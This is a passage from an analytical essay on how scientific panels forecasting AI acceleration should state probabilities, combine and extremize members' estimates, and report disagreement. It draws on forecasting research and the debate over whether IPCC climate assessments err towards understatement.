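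Other results suggest that stating uncertainty can reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range of projected Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes parallel trials in Norway and the US. In Norway, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy, while in the US the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

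These studies concern uncertain quantities, so they don't show whether people trust "a 20% chance" more than "unlikely". The vague sentence that did the most damage is more like "there is uncertainty about future progress" than a defined probability word. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) offers a closer comparison. Forecasters who had given an event a low probability kept more credibility with numbers than with words if the event then happened, but less if it didn't. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. If a panel puts a large acceleration at 20%, using a number may therefore help it keep some credibility if the acceleration happens, when governments would be angriest, but lose some in the more probable case where it doesn't.

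### The case against numbers

The most serious objection to numbers is that they can suggest knowledge the panel doesn't have. The 20% in METR's study looks the same as a 20% chance of rain, but the rain forecast rests on thousands of similar days, while METR's figure was the median answer of eight people to a question about something that has never happened. Eight other people might have said 10% or 40%. The UK government says it uses words because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and percentages could make them seem too precise.

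Friedman and colleagues' results weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. Their forecasters also relied mainly on judgment, and their distinctions still carried information. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. A word with a defined range is also a numerical claim. A panel that can't defend "15–25%" may be able to defend "0–33%", but it still needs grounds for ruling out 50% before it can write "unlikely". According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the UK government publishes percentages in its national risk register even for terrorist and cyber attacks, whose likelihood analysts assess with the yardstick.

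Numbers are also easy to quote without their caveats. A newspaper can put "20% chance of AI explosion" in a headline and leave out the date, the threshold and the small sample. Even the *International AI Safety Report* dropped the 2029 deadline when it repeated METR's figures. But words also lose their meaning in retelling. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how people pass on messages from official documents and found that numbers were more likely than words to be relayed accurately and without bias. That doesn't show that people also pass on the caveats. A panel can make this more likely by putting the date and any condition in the same sentence as the probability.

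For a consensus body, the most important objection to giving a single number is that members may not agree on one. An expert who thinks the chance is 5% and another who thinks it is 30% can both sign "unlikely (0–33%)", but neither would sign "about 20%" without arguing about it first. With a deadline approaching, they might end up making no statement, which would help governments less than a wide range.

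Some evidence suggests that working groups get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added them to its reports between 2004 and 2011, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first, especially percentages, because readers might think someone had calculated them. Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that the analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments. But this was his own account of one unit, whose members did not represent rival schools of thought or many countries, so an international panel might find it harder to adopt numbers.

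Easy agreement on a word can also be a warning sign. Members who want governments to act and members who want them to wait may both prefer an undefined word, because each side can later explain it in its own way. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) ran experiments in which people communicated estimates to others, including one in which academics reported research results to policymakers. People in these experiments used words strategically when they wanted to persuade.

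### Which format for which claim

When a panel states a probability, the evidence favours including a number or range in the same sentence, preferably before the probability word. How precise the number or range should be depends on the claim.

| Type of claim | Format | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A measured past trend | The measurement and its margin of error, with no probability | "rose 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8)" |
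| A dated event with an agreed test | A rounded number, then the word | "about a 20% chance (unlikely)" |
| The same, if the panel can't defend one figure | The narrowest range it can defend, then the word | "a 10–30% chance (unlikely)" |
| A dated event with a chance below 5% | An upper limit or a range in numbers | "less than a 1% chance" |
| An outcome that depends on the reader's decision | A separate probability for each choice | "about 20% without a slowdown, 5% with one" |
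| A cause that nobody can yet test | Ratings of the evidence and agreement | "limited evidence, low agreement" |

The probabilities in the examples are illustrations. The words follow the IPCC's scale, and a panel that adopted another would have to change them.

Weak evidence isn't a sufficient reason to withhold a probability. ODNI tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", and a government that must decide now will use some probability, even if only implicitly. Intelligence agencies publish an estimate and separately describe its weak foundations. This practice suits AI acceleration better than the IPCC's requirement of high confidence before giving a probability.

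A panel should give no probability until its members agree on what would count as the event. It should also give none if they can't rule out any part of the scale, because a range of 0–100% is uninformative. In either case, it should state that it is giving no probability and describe the definition or evidence it lacks. If it writes "plausible" or "a realistic possibility" instead, some readers will take the phrase for an estimate, and those who know the British yardstick will read "a realistic possibility" as 40 to 50%.

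## Combining a panel's judgments and reporting disagreement

Panel members who agree on what would count as an AI acceleration may still give it probabilities ranging from 2% to 40%. The panel's published judgment then depends partly on who has to approve the text and partly on the formula for combining their estimates.

### Who has to agree to the text

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they only "accept" the chapters of the full reports. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), acceptance means that governments consider the chapters a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. After that, authors may make substantive changes to a chapter only to keep it consistent with the approved summary. A phrase that delegates negotiated for the summary can therefore end up in the chapter.

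The IPCC's procedures, reproduced by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA (2016)), call for "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If the approving body can't reach consensus on a report, it must explain the differing views and record them on request. Approving bodies consist of governments, so the rule is of little use to an author who disagrees with colleagues about a probability.

People who know the process disagree about how much it changes the science. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter in the same book as *Uncertainty*, quotes John Houghton, a senior IPCC figure, as saying in 2007 that nobody had changed the summaries for political or ideological reasons. Social scientists have increasingly challenged that view. One case they have studied is the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. *Changing climate change*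 recounts that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions at the 2013 approval meeting, where the budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The scientists who wrote the relevant IPCC chapter had heard that objections were coming and had prepared its text accordingly, and the finding survived.

Other findings may never reach the meeting. According to *Uncertainty*, IPCC authors sometimes decide in advance that a statement is too contentious to defend, so they leave it in the main report or the technical summary, which get less scrutiny. A panel that worked this way could report its 20% chance of a large AI acceleration only in a chapter that few ministers would read.

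Government approval doesn't always make the text milder, though. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from the IPCC's six assessments and their press coverage. The summaries for policymakers stayed within the accepted scientific ranges but leaned towards the more severe end of the evidence in the technical summaries, mainly by emphasising larger effects. Authors and governments produce the summaries together, so the result doesn't isolate the governments' influence, and comparing matched claims misses any finding that the authors dropped.

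Governments have much less power over the *International AI Safety Report*. Outside specialists review early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to the advisory panel of national nominees, senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers incorporate this feedback "where appropriate". The writers can therefore keep a probability that a government or company dislikes, but they can also soften one without outsiders knowing who objected. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual writer or adviser, so if it stated its own probability of an acceleration, readers could not assume that any particular person believed the number.

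The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its preliminary report and are responsible for its content. The report represents a "broad consensus", which doesn't require every member to endorse every point. The panel calls this agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning that it is not unanimous. This rule makes it easier to publish a specific number, because one sceptic can't block it. But a reader who sees "about 20%" can't tell whether 39 members accept the figure or 25 do. The panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, so it could report how many members accept each figure.

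Before the UN settled the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that experts draft the annual report by consensus and include all credible positions. A council of 40 governments could then amend the text by a two-thirds majority, and any single government could add a footnote of dissent. An amendment could replace the experts' "20%" with "possible", whereas a footnote would leave the 20% in place and show who rejected it. The UN did not give governments the power to amend the panel's findings, but the panel could still let its own members add dissenting footnotes.

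A panel that approves its text one sentence at a time can also contradict itself, so someone has to read the approved sentences together. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that reasonable ways of combining judgments can yield inconsistent results. Suppose a third of the members believe that AI will double researchers' output and that doubled output will speed up AI progress. Another third believe only the first claim, and the rest believe only the second. Two thirds of the panel support each claim, but only one third accept both, so the panel would approve both premises and reject the conclusion that AI will speed up AI progress.

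### Averaging 20% and 8%

The simplest way to combine the 20% from the AI experts in METR's pilot study with the superforecasters' 8% is to average them, which gives 14%.

This gives the two groups equal weight. Weighting them by size (eight experts and ten superforecasters) would give 13%. In a panel of 40 whose members each held one group's view or the other's, the average would be 17% if 30 agreed with the experts and 11% if only ten did. Whoever appoints the members therefore has some influence over the number.

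Many forecasters average log-odds instead. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is 4 to 1 against and 8% is 11.5 to 1 against. Averaging in log-odds means taking the logarithm of each forecast's odds, averaging the logarithms and converting the result back. For two forecasts, this is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root. The square root of 4 times 11.5 is about 6.8, which gives odds of 6.8 to 1 against, or a probability of about 13%.

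The difference between 14% and 13% hardly matters, but the gap between the two methods grows when opinions are further apart. METR also asked participants about four extreme societal events, including a halving or doubling of global energy consumption within a year. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The plain average of 18% and 0.5% is about 9%, while the log-odds average is about 3%. Averaging log-odds gives a lot of influence to anyone who is nearly certain, which helps if that person knows something the others don't and hurts if they are merely overconfident.

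Log-odds averages also may not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts assigns 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Plain averaging gives each event one third, but log-odds averaging gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A panel that pooled its probabilities for the OECD's four trajectories this way could have the same problem and would then have to rescale the results to 100%.

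Members can also game an average. If five members privately believe 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%, their average is 20%, but the member at 35% can raise it to 32% by reporting 95%. The median, the middle answer, would stay at 20%. The median's weakness is that it doesn't reflect how far a minority is from the middle, so it would also stay at 20% if that member sincerely believed 95%.

### Extremizing can weaken a warning

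Statisticians often extremize a pooled forecast, which usually means moving it further from 50%. They reason that each forecaster has only part of the available information and is therefore cautious, so someone with all of it could be more confident than the average.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. A forecaster who sees it land heads should give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If two forecasters saw the same toss, their combined answer should still be 2/3. But if they saw separate tosses of the same coin, and both came up heads, it should be 4/5. Both forecasters report 2/3 either way, so nobody can tell from their numbers alone whether to extremize.

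A common correction, meant to improve accuracy, is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a formula of this kind with a single adjustable parameter, using data from more than 1,300 experts. If a panel applied an exponent of 1.5 to the pilot study's figures, 6.8 to 1 against would become nearly 18 to 1 against, or about 5%. On the IPCC's scale, the wording would change from "unlikely" to "very unlikely". Both groups in the study had given figures above 5%, so the correction would have produced a weaker warning than either group gave.

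An exponent of 1.5 is fairly mild. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes an algorithm from a forecasting tournament that would lower a diverse group's 30% forecast to 15% or 10%, which corresponds to exponents of about 2 and 2.6. The essay uses this to argue that even if ten essays from different sources all put the chance of transformative AI at about 20%, readers should settle on a lower estimate.

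That advice depends on the forecasters' starting probability. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) defines extremizing as a move away from the probability that everyone would have given before looking at their own evidence. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

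The coin example shows why this matters for warnings. If the basket holds nine fair coins and the two-headed one, the starting probability that the chosen coin is two-headed is 10%. A forecaster who sees one toss land heads should raise that to 18%. If two forecasters see separate tosses and both say 18%, the correct combined probability is 31%. Moving their forecast away from 50% with an exponent of 1.5 would instead lower it to about 9%.

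The same exponent can therefore raise or lower the pilot study's pooled 13%, depending on the starting probability:

| Starting probability of a threefold acceleration | Pooled forecast after extremizing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 2% | 28% |

Someone who considers such an acceleration unprecedented might start at a probability of 2% and conclude that two independent groups arriving at 8% and 20% had both found reasons for concern. Someone who starts at 50% would find the same figures reassuring. Weather records provide the starting probability for Phoenix, but there are no comparable records for AI acceleration, and panel members would probably disagree about the starting point as much as about the forecast.

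Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, calculated how well methods of combining expert estimates perform in the worst case. They scored each method by how much it improves on the starting estimate, as a percentage of the improvement possible for someone with all the experts' information. With two experts, picking one at random achieves at least 50%, averaging them at least 71%, and extremizing (moving the average further from a known starting estimate) at least 76%. If the starting estimate is unknown, no method does substantially better than averaging. These results assume that each extra expert adds less new information than the last.

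That assumption can fail. Suppose two experts each see one random digit, 0 or 1, and an event happens exactly when the digits differ. Each expert will forecast 50%, even though their two digits together determine the outcome. No formula could recover that outcome from two forecasts of 50%. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, prove that asking experts structured questions beyond their own forecasts can greatly improve the combined forecast. This is a reason for panels to collect members' evidence and reasoning along with their probabilities.

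The case for extremizing is strongest when members are well calibrated, hold different evidence and share a known starting probability. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), averages of forecasts by close collaborators need little extremizing, while averages of forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when members share information, the average can instead need moving back towards the starting probability. They tested their methods on loan defaults and defective used cars, where there are thousands of known outcomes from which to estimate how large the correction should be.

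Members of an AI panel have mostly read the same few studies, and nobody has a set of past accelerations on which to test an extremizing correction. It is therefore safer for a panel to publish the plain average or median. If it does extremize, it should also publish the unadjusted figure, since a government might otherwise mistake a drop in probability caused by the adjustment for evidence of lower risk.

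### When one range hides two camps

A range can hide as much disagreement among experts as an average can. Shaping Tomorrow's World points out that a probability "between .1 and .9" could mean that every expert finds the whole range credible, or that some experts say 10% and others 90%. In a panel of 40, the first case would mean that all 40 are very uncertain, while the second might mean that 20 are confident in 10% and 20 are confident in 90%. The average in that second case would be 50%, which no member believes.

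A government should respond differently when nobody on the panel knows the answer than when the panel is split into two camps. If nobody knows, it can pay for research or choose measures that it can reverse. If there are two camps, it needs to find out what they disagree about, because a single experiment or a few months of new data might show which is right. It should also expect the panel's figure to change a lot if one camp persuades the other.

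A panel should at least publish separate figures for each group. "AI experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%" takes up little more space than "about 14%", and it shows that the people who know the technology best were more worried than the people with the best general forecasting records. Readers may then pick whichever group suits them, though. Medians can also hide disagreement within each group, which a small chart with one dot per member would show. METR warned that some of its aggregate figures were fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

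A minority statement suits a panel in which most members agree. It should give a number and a reason, such as "Four of the 40 members put the chance below 2%, because they expect shortages of computing power to prevent such a rise." Readers can check that reason against later events. Naming the four would make them accountable, but could also expose them to pressure from employers or governments. A minority statement can also give a fringe view too much prominence. Morse and colleagues favour a norm of including all credible positions, but someone has to decide which positions are credible.

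Conditional probabilities can show what the groups on a panel disagree about. The pilot study's two groups almost agreed when they assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, giving probabilities of 20.5% and 18%. A panel could report "about a 20% chance if AI systems outperform researchers on such projects" with both groups' support, and explain that they disagreed mainly about the unconditional probability. METR concluded that seeing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

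A panel has to choose the condition carefully. Both groups expected to learn little from a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many participants already expected AI to reach it by 2027. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration also did not resolve the groups' disagreement about extreme societal events. They disagreed about what acceleration would do to the world, so a panel divided in this way would have to report two figures for such events even if it agreed on the chance of acceleration.

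None of this is possible unless the panel records what its members think before they influence one another, as the IPCC's guidance suggests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants forecast the risk of biological harm from AI, then learned the results of a randomised trial of AI assistance in laboratory work and saw one another's forecasts. Their estimates then moved into a notably narrower range. The convergence could reflect learning from the trial, deference to the group or both.

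A panel can separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of discussion by asking members for private estimates three times: at the start, after they have read the evidence, and after they have discussed it. If the spread narrows only in the discussion, the chair should ask which argument changed people's minds. Private estimates also make it harder for a senior member to set the panel's number by speaking first. This process takes extra time and creates a written record of disagreement that someone may later leak.

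### Reporting outcomes outside the likely range

Some serious outcomes are too uncertain to include in a panel's main estimate but still need to be reported. The IPCC has faced this problem with the polar ice sheets, whose rapid breakup could raise sea levels much faster than in its main projections. In 2007 its authors noted that they had left rapid ice flow out of their assessment. The guidance for the next report encouraged authors to describe the extremes of a distribution as well as its middle. This matters in practice because, as *Uncertainty* notes, a levee built for the middle of the projected range is very different from one built for the high end.

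In the physical science volume of its Sixth Assessment, published in 2021, the IPCC projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, relative to 1995–2014, if emissions were very high. In a separate, low-confidence statement, it said that deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave meant it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. The IPCC called such outcomes "low-likelihood, high-impact". Planners could use the likely range for ordinary coastal defences and consider the higher figure for a nuclear power station.

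An AI panel could present rapid acceleration in the same way. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index and invented figures, it might write:

> In 2027 and 2028, the highest public score will likely (66–100%) rise by 20 to 45 points. It could rise by 49 points or more, equal to six years of progress at the pace before April 2024, if AI systems take over much of AI research. Members' estimates of the chance of such a rise range from 5% to 25%.

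A finance ministry can plan around the first sentence, and a security ministry can learn from the rest what could go wrong and how. The example also includes a probability, unlike the IPCC's statement about 2 metres. The IPCC's phrase "cannot be ruled out", like Kent's "possible", doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is.

Even with a number, the format has drawbacks. A journalist may report the extreme case as the forecast, and a busy official may read only the likely range. Panel members who want a less controversial report may also agree to move an uncomfortable outcome out of the main estimate so that it attracts less argument. A threefold acceleration may belong in the main estimate, because the pilot study's experts gave it a one-in-five chance, and few governments would treat a major flood with those odds as a remote contingency. The format seems better suited to something like a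 tenfold acceleration, provided the panel can describe how it might happen.

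## The claim that climate assessments err on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists have tended to understate the danger, although opponents of climate policy often accuse them of exaggerating it. They proposed that scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a reassuring one, so their assessments tend to be less alarming than they should be. Brysse and colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama" and suspected that it affects groups writing an assessment more than scientists working alone.

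A government that accepts this thesis might assume that when a panel calls an outcome "unlikely", the true chance is somewhat higher than the word implies. If the thesis is wrong, the government would overestimate risks. Nearly all the evidence comes from climate science, where some projections are now old enough to check.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

Critics call an assessment conservative when its central estimate is too low, when its range leaves out the worst outcomes, or when its wording is weaker than its authors' beliefs. An assessment can have one of these faults without the others.

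Suppose a panel forecasts how far the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise in 2027 and 2028. Its central estimate of 30 points is too low if, over many such forecasts, results usually exceed the estimates. Its range of 20 to 45 points ends too low if the panel ignored the chance that AI takes over much of AI research, on the grounds that nobody can model that. Its wording is too weak if members privately see a 20% chance of six years of progress in two years, but the panel writes only that this "cannot be ruled out".

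Brysse and colleagues treat low central estimates, shortened ranges and weak wording as signs of one tendency, but the evidence is much better for some of these faults than for others. Enough observations can reveal that a central estimate was too low. To detect a shortened range, a reviewer has to compare what the authors knew with what they included, and to detect weak wording, someone has to find out what the authors believed.

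### Were the central estimates too low?

Brysse and colleagues relied on others' comparisons of IPCC projections with observations. In 2007 Rahmstorf and colleagues checked the IPCC's 2001 report. The report had projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Global temperature had risen by 0.33 °C in 16 years, which was in the upper part of the projected range.

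Another review, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* (2009), put sea-level rise at about 80% above past IPCC projections. It also found that Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking far faster than models had simulated, and that the upper ocean had absorbed 50% more heat than earlier calculations suggested. Temperature had risen about as fast as projected. The US National Research Council concluded that year that IPCC projections might have been too conservative in several areas.

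These reviews share much of their data and return to the same few quantities, so they are not independent tests. Their findings also depend on which reports they cover. Roger Pielke Jr. found in 2008 that the IPCC's first report, from 1990, had projected too much warming and too much sea-level rise. Brysse and colleagues describe a tendency towards "no bias or toward underestimation" in the three reports that followed it.

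A longer record has since weakened the case on sea level. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison of the IPCC's mid-1990s projections with three decades of satellite measurements. heise online's *Climate change* reports that the IPCC's most likely value was 8 cm and that the satellites measured 9 cm. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 cm, so its other errors must have offset about half of that. The ice estimate supports the claim that scientists erred on the low side, but the projected total was accurate enough for coastal planning.

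In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo also found that regional projections agreed well with observations across 96% of the ocean's area. For the part of sea-level change that comes from added water, such as meltwater, the projections tended to be too high, which is the opposite of what the least-drama thesis predicts.

Temperature provides the best test. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature. Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and one came from each of the first three IPCC reports. Ten were consistent with observed temperatures up to 2017, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

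A temperature projection can be wrong because the model misjudges how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers misjudge future emissions. The middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 paper overestimated warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed too much growth in methane and halocarbons. To separate these two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming the models and the real climate produced for a given change in the Earth's energy balance. By that measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The researchers found no sign that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

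Global temperature is the most prominent number in climate science, so a general aversion to drama should affect projections of it. However, most of these projections came from individual research teams and only three came from IPCC reports, so they can't rule out an aversion that appears only when a large group has to agree on a text.

### The sea-level range that left out rapid ice flow

Supporters of the thesis most often cite the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise. If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates, which could take from a few centuries to a few millennia, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres. In the decade before the report, researchers saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than models had simulated.

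The IPCC had at least four options, according to Brysse and colleagues. It could use the models and explain their limitations. It could estimate the ice sheet's contribution with several simplified methods and discuss how credible each was. It could publish a total that left out any acceleration of the ice and call it a probable lower bound. Or it could add up what it could calculate reasonably well, mainly the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces, and assume that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its current rate.

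They chose the last option, which gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 metres.

The summary, as RealClimate (2007) quotes it, disclosed that the models lacked "the full effects of changes in ice sheet flow". It also said that the midpoints were within 10% of the 2001 report's averages, and that the ranges were narrower mainly because scientists understood some of the uncertainties better. The central estimate had therefore barely changed, but the top of the range had come down while concern about the ice sheets was growing.

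Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, objected that readers would remember the numbers and not the caveat. News reports were already describing "reduced" projections. Hansen proposed a different calculation, in which ice sheets add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and their contribution doubles every decade. Over nine decades, this adds up to about 5 metres. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove the ten-year doubling time, and a 20-year doubling time would give only about half a metre from the same starting point.

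That sensitivity helps explain why the IPCC authors refused to give a figure. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and lead author, said that many people had urged them to extrapolate but "[we] dug our heels in". Several authors later told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best decision possible with the information they had. Much of the new work on simplified estimates had not yet been peer reviewed.

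But the authors could have declined to estimate the extra ice loss without printing an upper limit that excluded it. They considered calling the total a probable lower bound, which would have required no new science. The IPCC's 2021 range for very high emissions started at 0.63 metres, above the top of the 2007 range. The scenarios and baselines differ, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, but the later figures suggest that the earlier range stopped too low. Sea-level measurements won't settle the question until late this century.

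Brysse and colleagues give two more examples of possible outcomes that fell outside the assessed range. Frozen ground in the Arctic holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, but the IPCC's projections left out the extra warming that would follow if it thawed. One large set of simulations had given a probability of nearly 5% that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 8 °C, but the IPCC's 2007 report did little to explore what that would mean. The IPCC had some reason not to rely on these simulations, because they used simplified models. In its next report, it judged warming of more than 6 °C from a doubling "very unlikely".

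### Did authors believe worse than they wrote?

Evidence that scientists weakened their wording comes mostly from interviews and recollections. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC assessments, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought this was partly because later authors became more careful after industry groups fiercely attacked Ben Santer, the lead author of a 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity.

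Shanklin also spoke of a "crying wolf principle", under which people who raise too many alarms lose their audience. Ozone researchers had learned this in February 1992, when NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Aircraft had measured very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that destroys ozone. But the reactions also need icy cloud particles, which form only in extreme cold, and the late winter was warmer than expected, so no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another government agency implied that the affair was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had a complete story to tell. A comparable Arctic hole did open in 2011, after a long spell of extreme cold.

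The 1992 warning overestimated the threat, so it can't be an example of understatement. Brysse and colleagues use it to show how a false alarm can hurt the scientists who raise it, and they knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too calm.

Hansen describes similar pressures from personal experience. In a court case over car emissions, a lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that sea level was likely to rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations. At a conference in the late 1980s, participants told a journalist that in a secret ballot, most of them would say greenhouse warming had probably begun. They were uncomfortable that Hansen had told Congress something they were reluctant to say themselves.

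A secret ballot would have been a good test, but nobody seems to have held one. The participants were guessing at their colleagues' views, and Shanklin was describing scientists in general. Hansen conceded that he couldn't see how to prove reticence existed. He also thought reticence suited the IPCC, because extreme care made its conclusions authoritative. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a separate report in plain language covering what the IPCC would not say.

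Other evidence on wording suggests that assessments can err towards more drama. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "more likely than not" that humans had contributed to an increase in intense tropical storms. In 2010, ten experts with a wide range of views found it uncertain whether past changes had exceeded natural variability. Galiani and colleagues compared IPCC texts and found that the summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the underlying evidence.

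The IPCC has also made at least one plain overstatement. Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* reported that a paragraph in the 2007 report of Working Group II, which covers impacts, claimed that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "is very high". The IPCC (2010) acknowledged that the estimates were poorly substantiated and that it had not properly applied its standards of evidence. This was one paragraph in a 938-page volume, and Brysse and colleagues were writing mainly about Working Group I, but the error does show that many rounds of review don't guarantee caution. Critics can also spot a false claim more easily than an omission, so famous examples of either are weak evidence of which is more common.

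### What a count of cautious words can show

*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) looked for conservatism in the language of Working Group I's contribution to the Fifth Assessment. It counted 3,191 calibrated terms, 1,979 expressing confidence and 1,212 expressing likelihood. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were in the low to medium range, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". Terms from the very ends of the scales made up no more than 8% in any part of the report. The paper called the tone "remarkably conservative" and contrasted it with the overwhelming scientific agreement that humans are changing the climate.

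A count like this shows how much doubt the text expresses, but not whether the doubt was justified. Suppose authors call 100 findings "likely". The count is 100 whether 80 or 97 of them turn out to be true. If 80 do, the word was a good choice, but if 97 do, the authors could have used a stronger word for most of them.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues explain that the count also tilts towards doubt because IPCC authors can state their firmest findings as plain facts, with no calibrated term to count. For example, the summary states as fact that the influences on the Earth's energy balance, taken together, warm the planet. It then rates ten separate influences, six of them with only low or medium confidence. The count therefore includes those six weak terms but omits the firm overall conclusion.

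Many of the "likely" terms come from another convention, because IPCC authors usually report a "likely range" for quantities such as future warming. If they had reported a wider "very likely" range from the same evidence, the count would have suggested more confidence.

Counting expressions of certainty is also a poor way to measure drama. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues grouped "very likely" with "very unlikely" because both express the same degree of certainty. The IPCC's judgment that an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic currents is "very unlikely" therefore counts as strong language, although it is reassuring. If authors followed the IPCC's guidance and described more severe but improbable outcomes, they would probably add low-confidence statements, so a more alarming report would score as more conservative.

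### Aversion to drama or a preference for numbers

Brysse and colleagues trace the tendency to scientists' values. Scientists admire restraint, objectivity and dispassion, and they distrust conclusions that provoke emotion. A researcher who announces something dramatic risks losing the respect of colleagues. Political attacks also encourage caution, but Brysse and colleagues doubted that they were the main cause, because the IPCC draws its authors from many countries and the pattern predates the worst attacks.

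"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" uses the debate in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs to show that the same values operate without political pressure. Many geologists preferred gradual explanations. The palaeontologist Dale Russell said that a colleague facing a catastrophic theory would favour whichever hypothesis satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Statistical convention is also conservative. Researchers commonly require 95% confidence before reporting an effect, which makes them less likely to announce something false but more likely to miss something real.

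Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist and co-author of the study of temperature projections, called the evidence for the thesis "weak tea" in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019). He thinks the sea-level and ozone cases show a bias towards quantitative over qualitative reasoning. For example, the IPCC left out rapid ice flow because it couldn't calculate it. He also thinks the cases show a need for clearer caveats when a prediction depends on something else, such as the weather.

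The two explanations agree about the 2007 range but make different predictions elsewhere. If scientists dislike drama, they would tone down even the alarming results they can calculate, whereas if they prefer numbers, they would publish those results and also leave out reassuring processes they can't calculate. The temperature record favours Schmidt's explanation, since warming is both alarming and calculable and the projections show no systematic bias. Arctic sea ice is harder to classify. It shrank faster than models projected, but flaws in the models could explain that without anyone having toned down the results.

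Schmidt also gives examples of scientists who readily made dramatic predictions. Some forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending a curve, and one team forecast imminent global cooling in 2008. Schmidt was among those who criticised the sea-ice forecasts, and he says the objection was that they lacked a physical basis. He and his colleagues made a dramatic prediction about Arctic ozone in 2005, which he says proved skilful.

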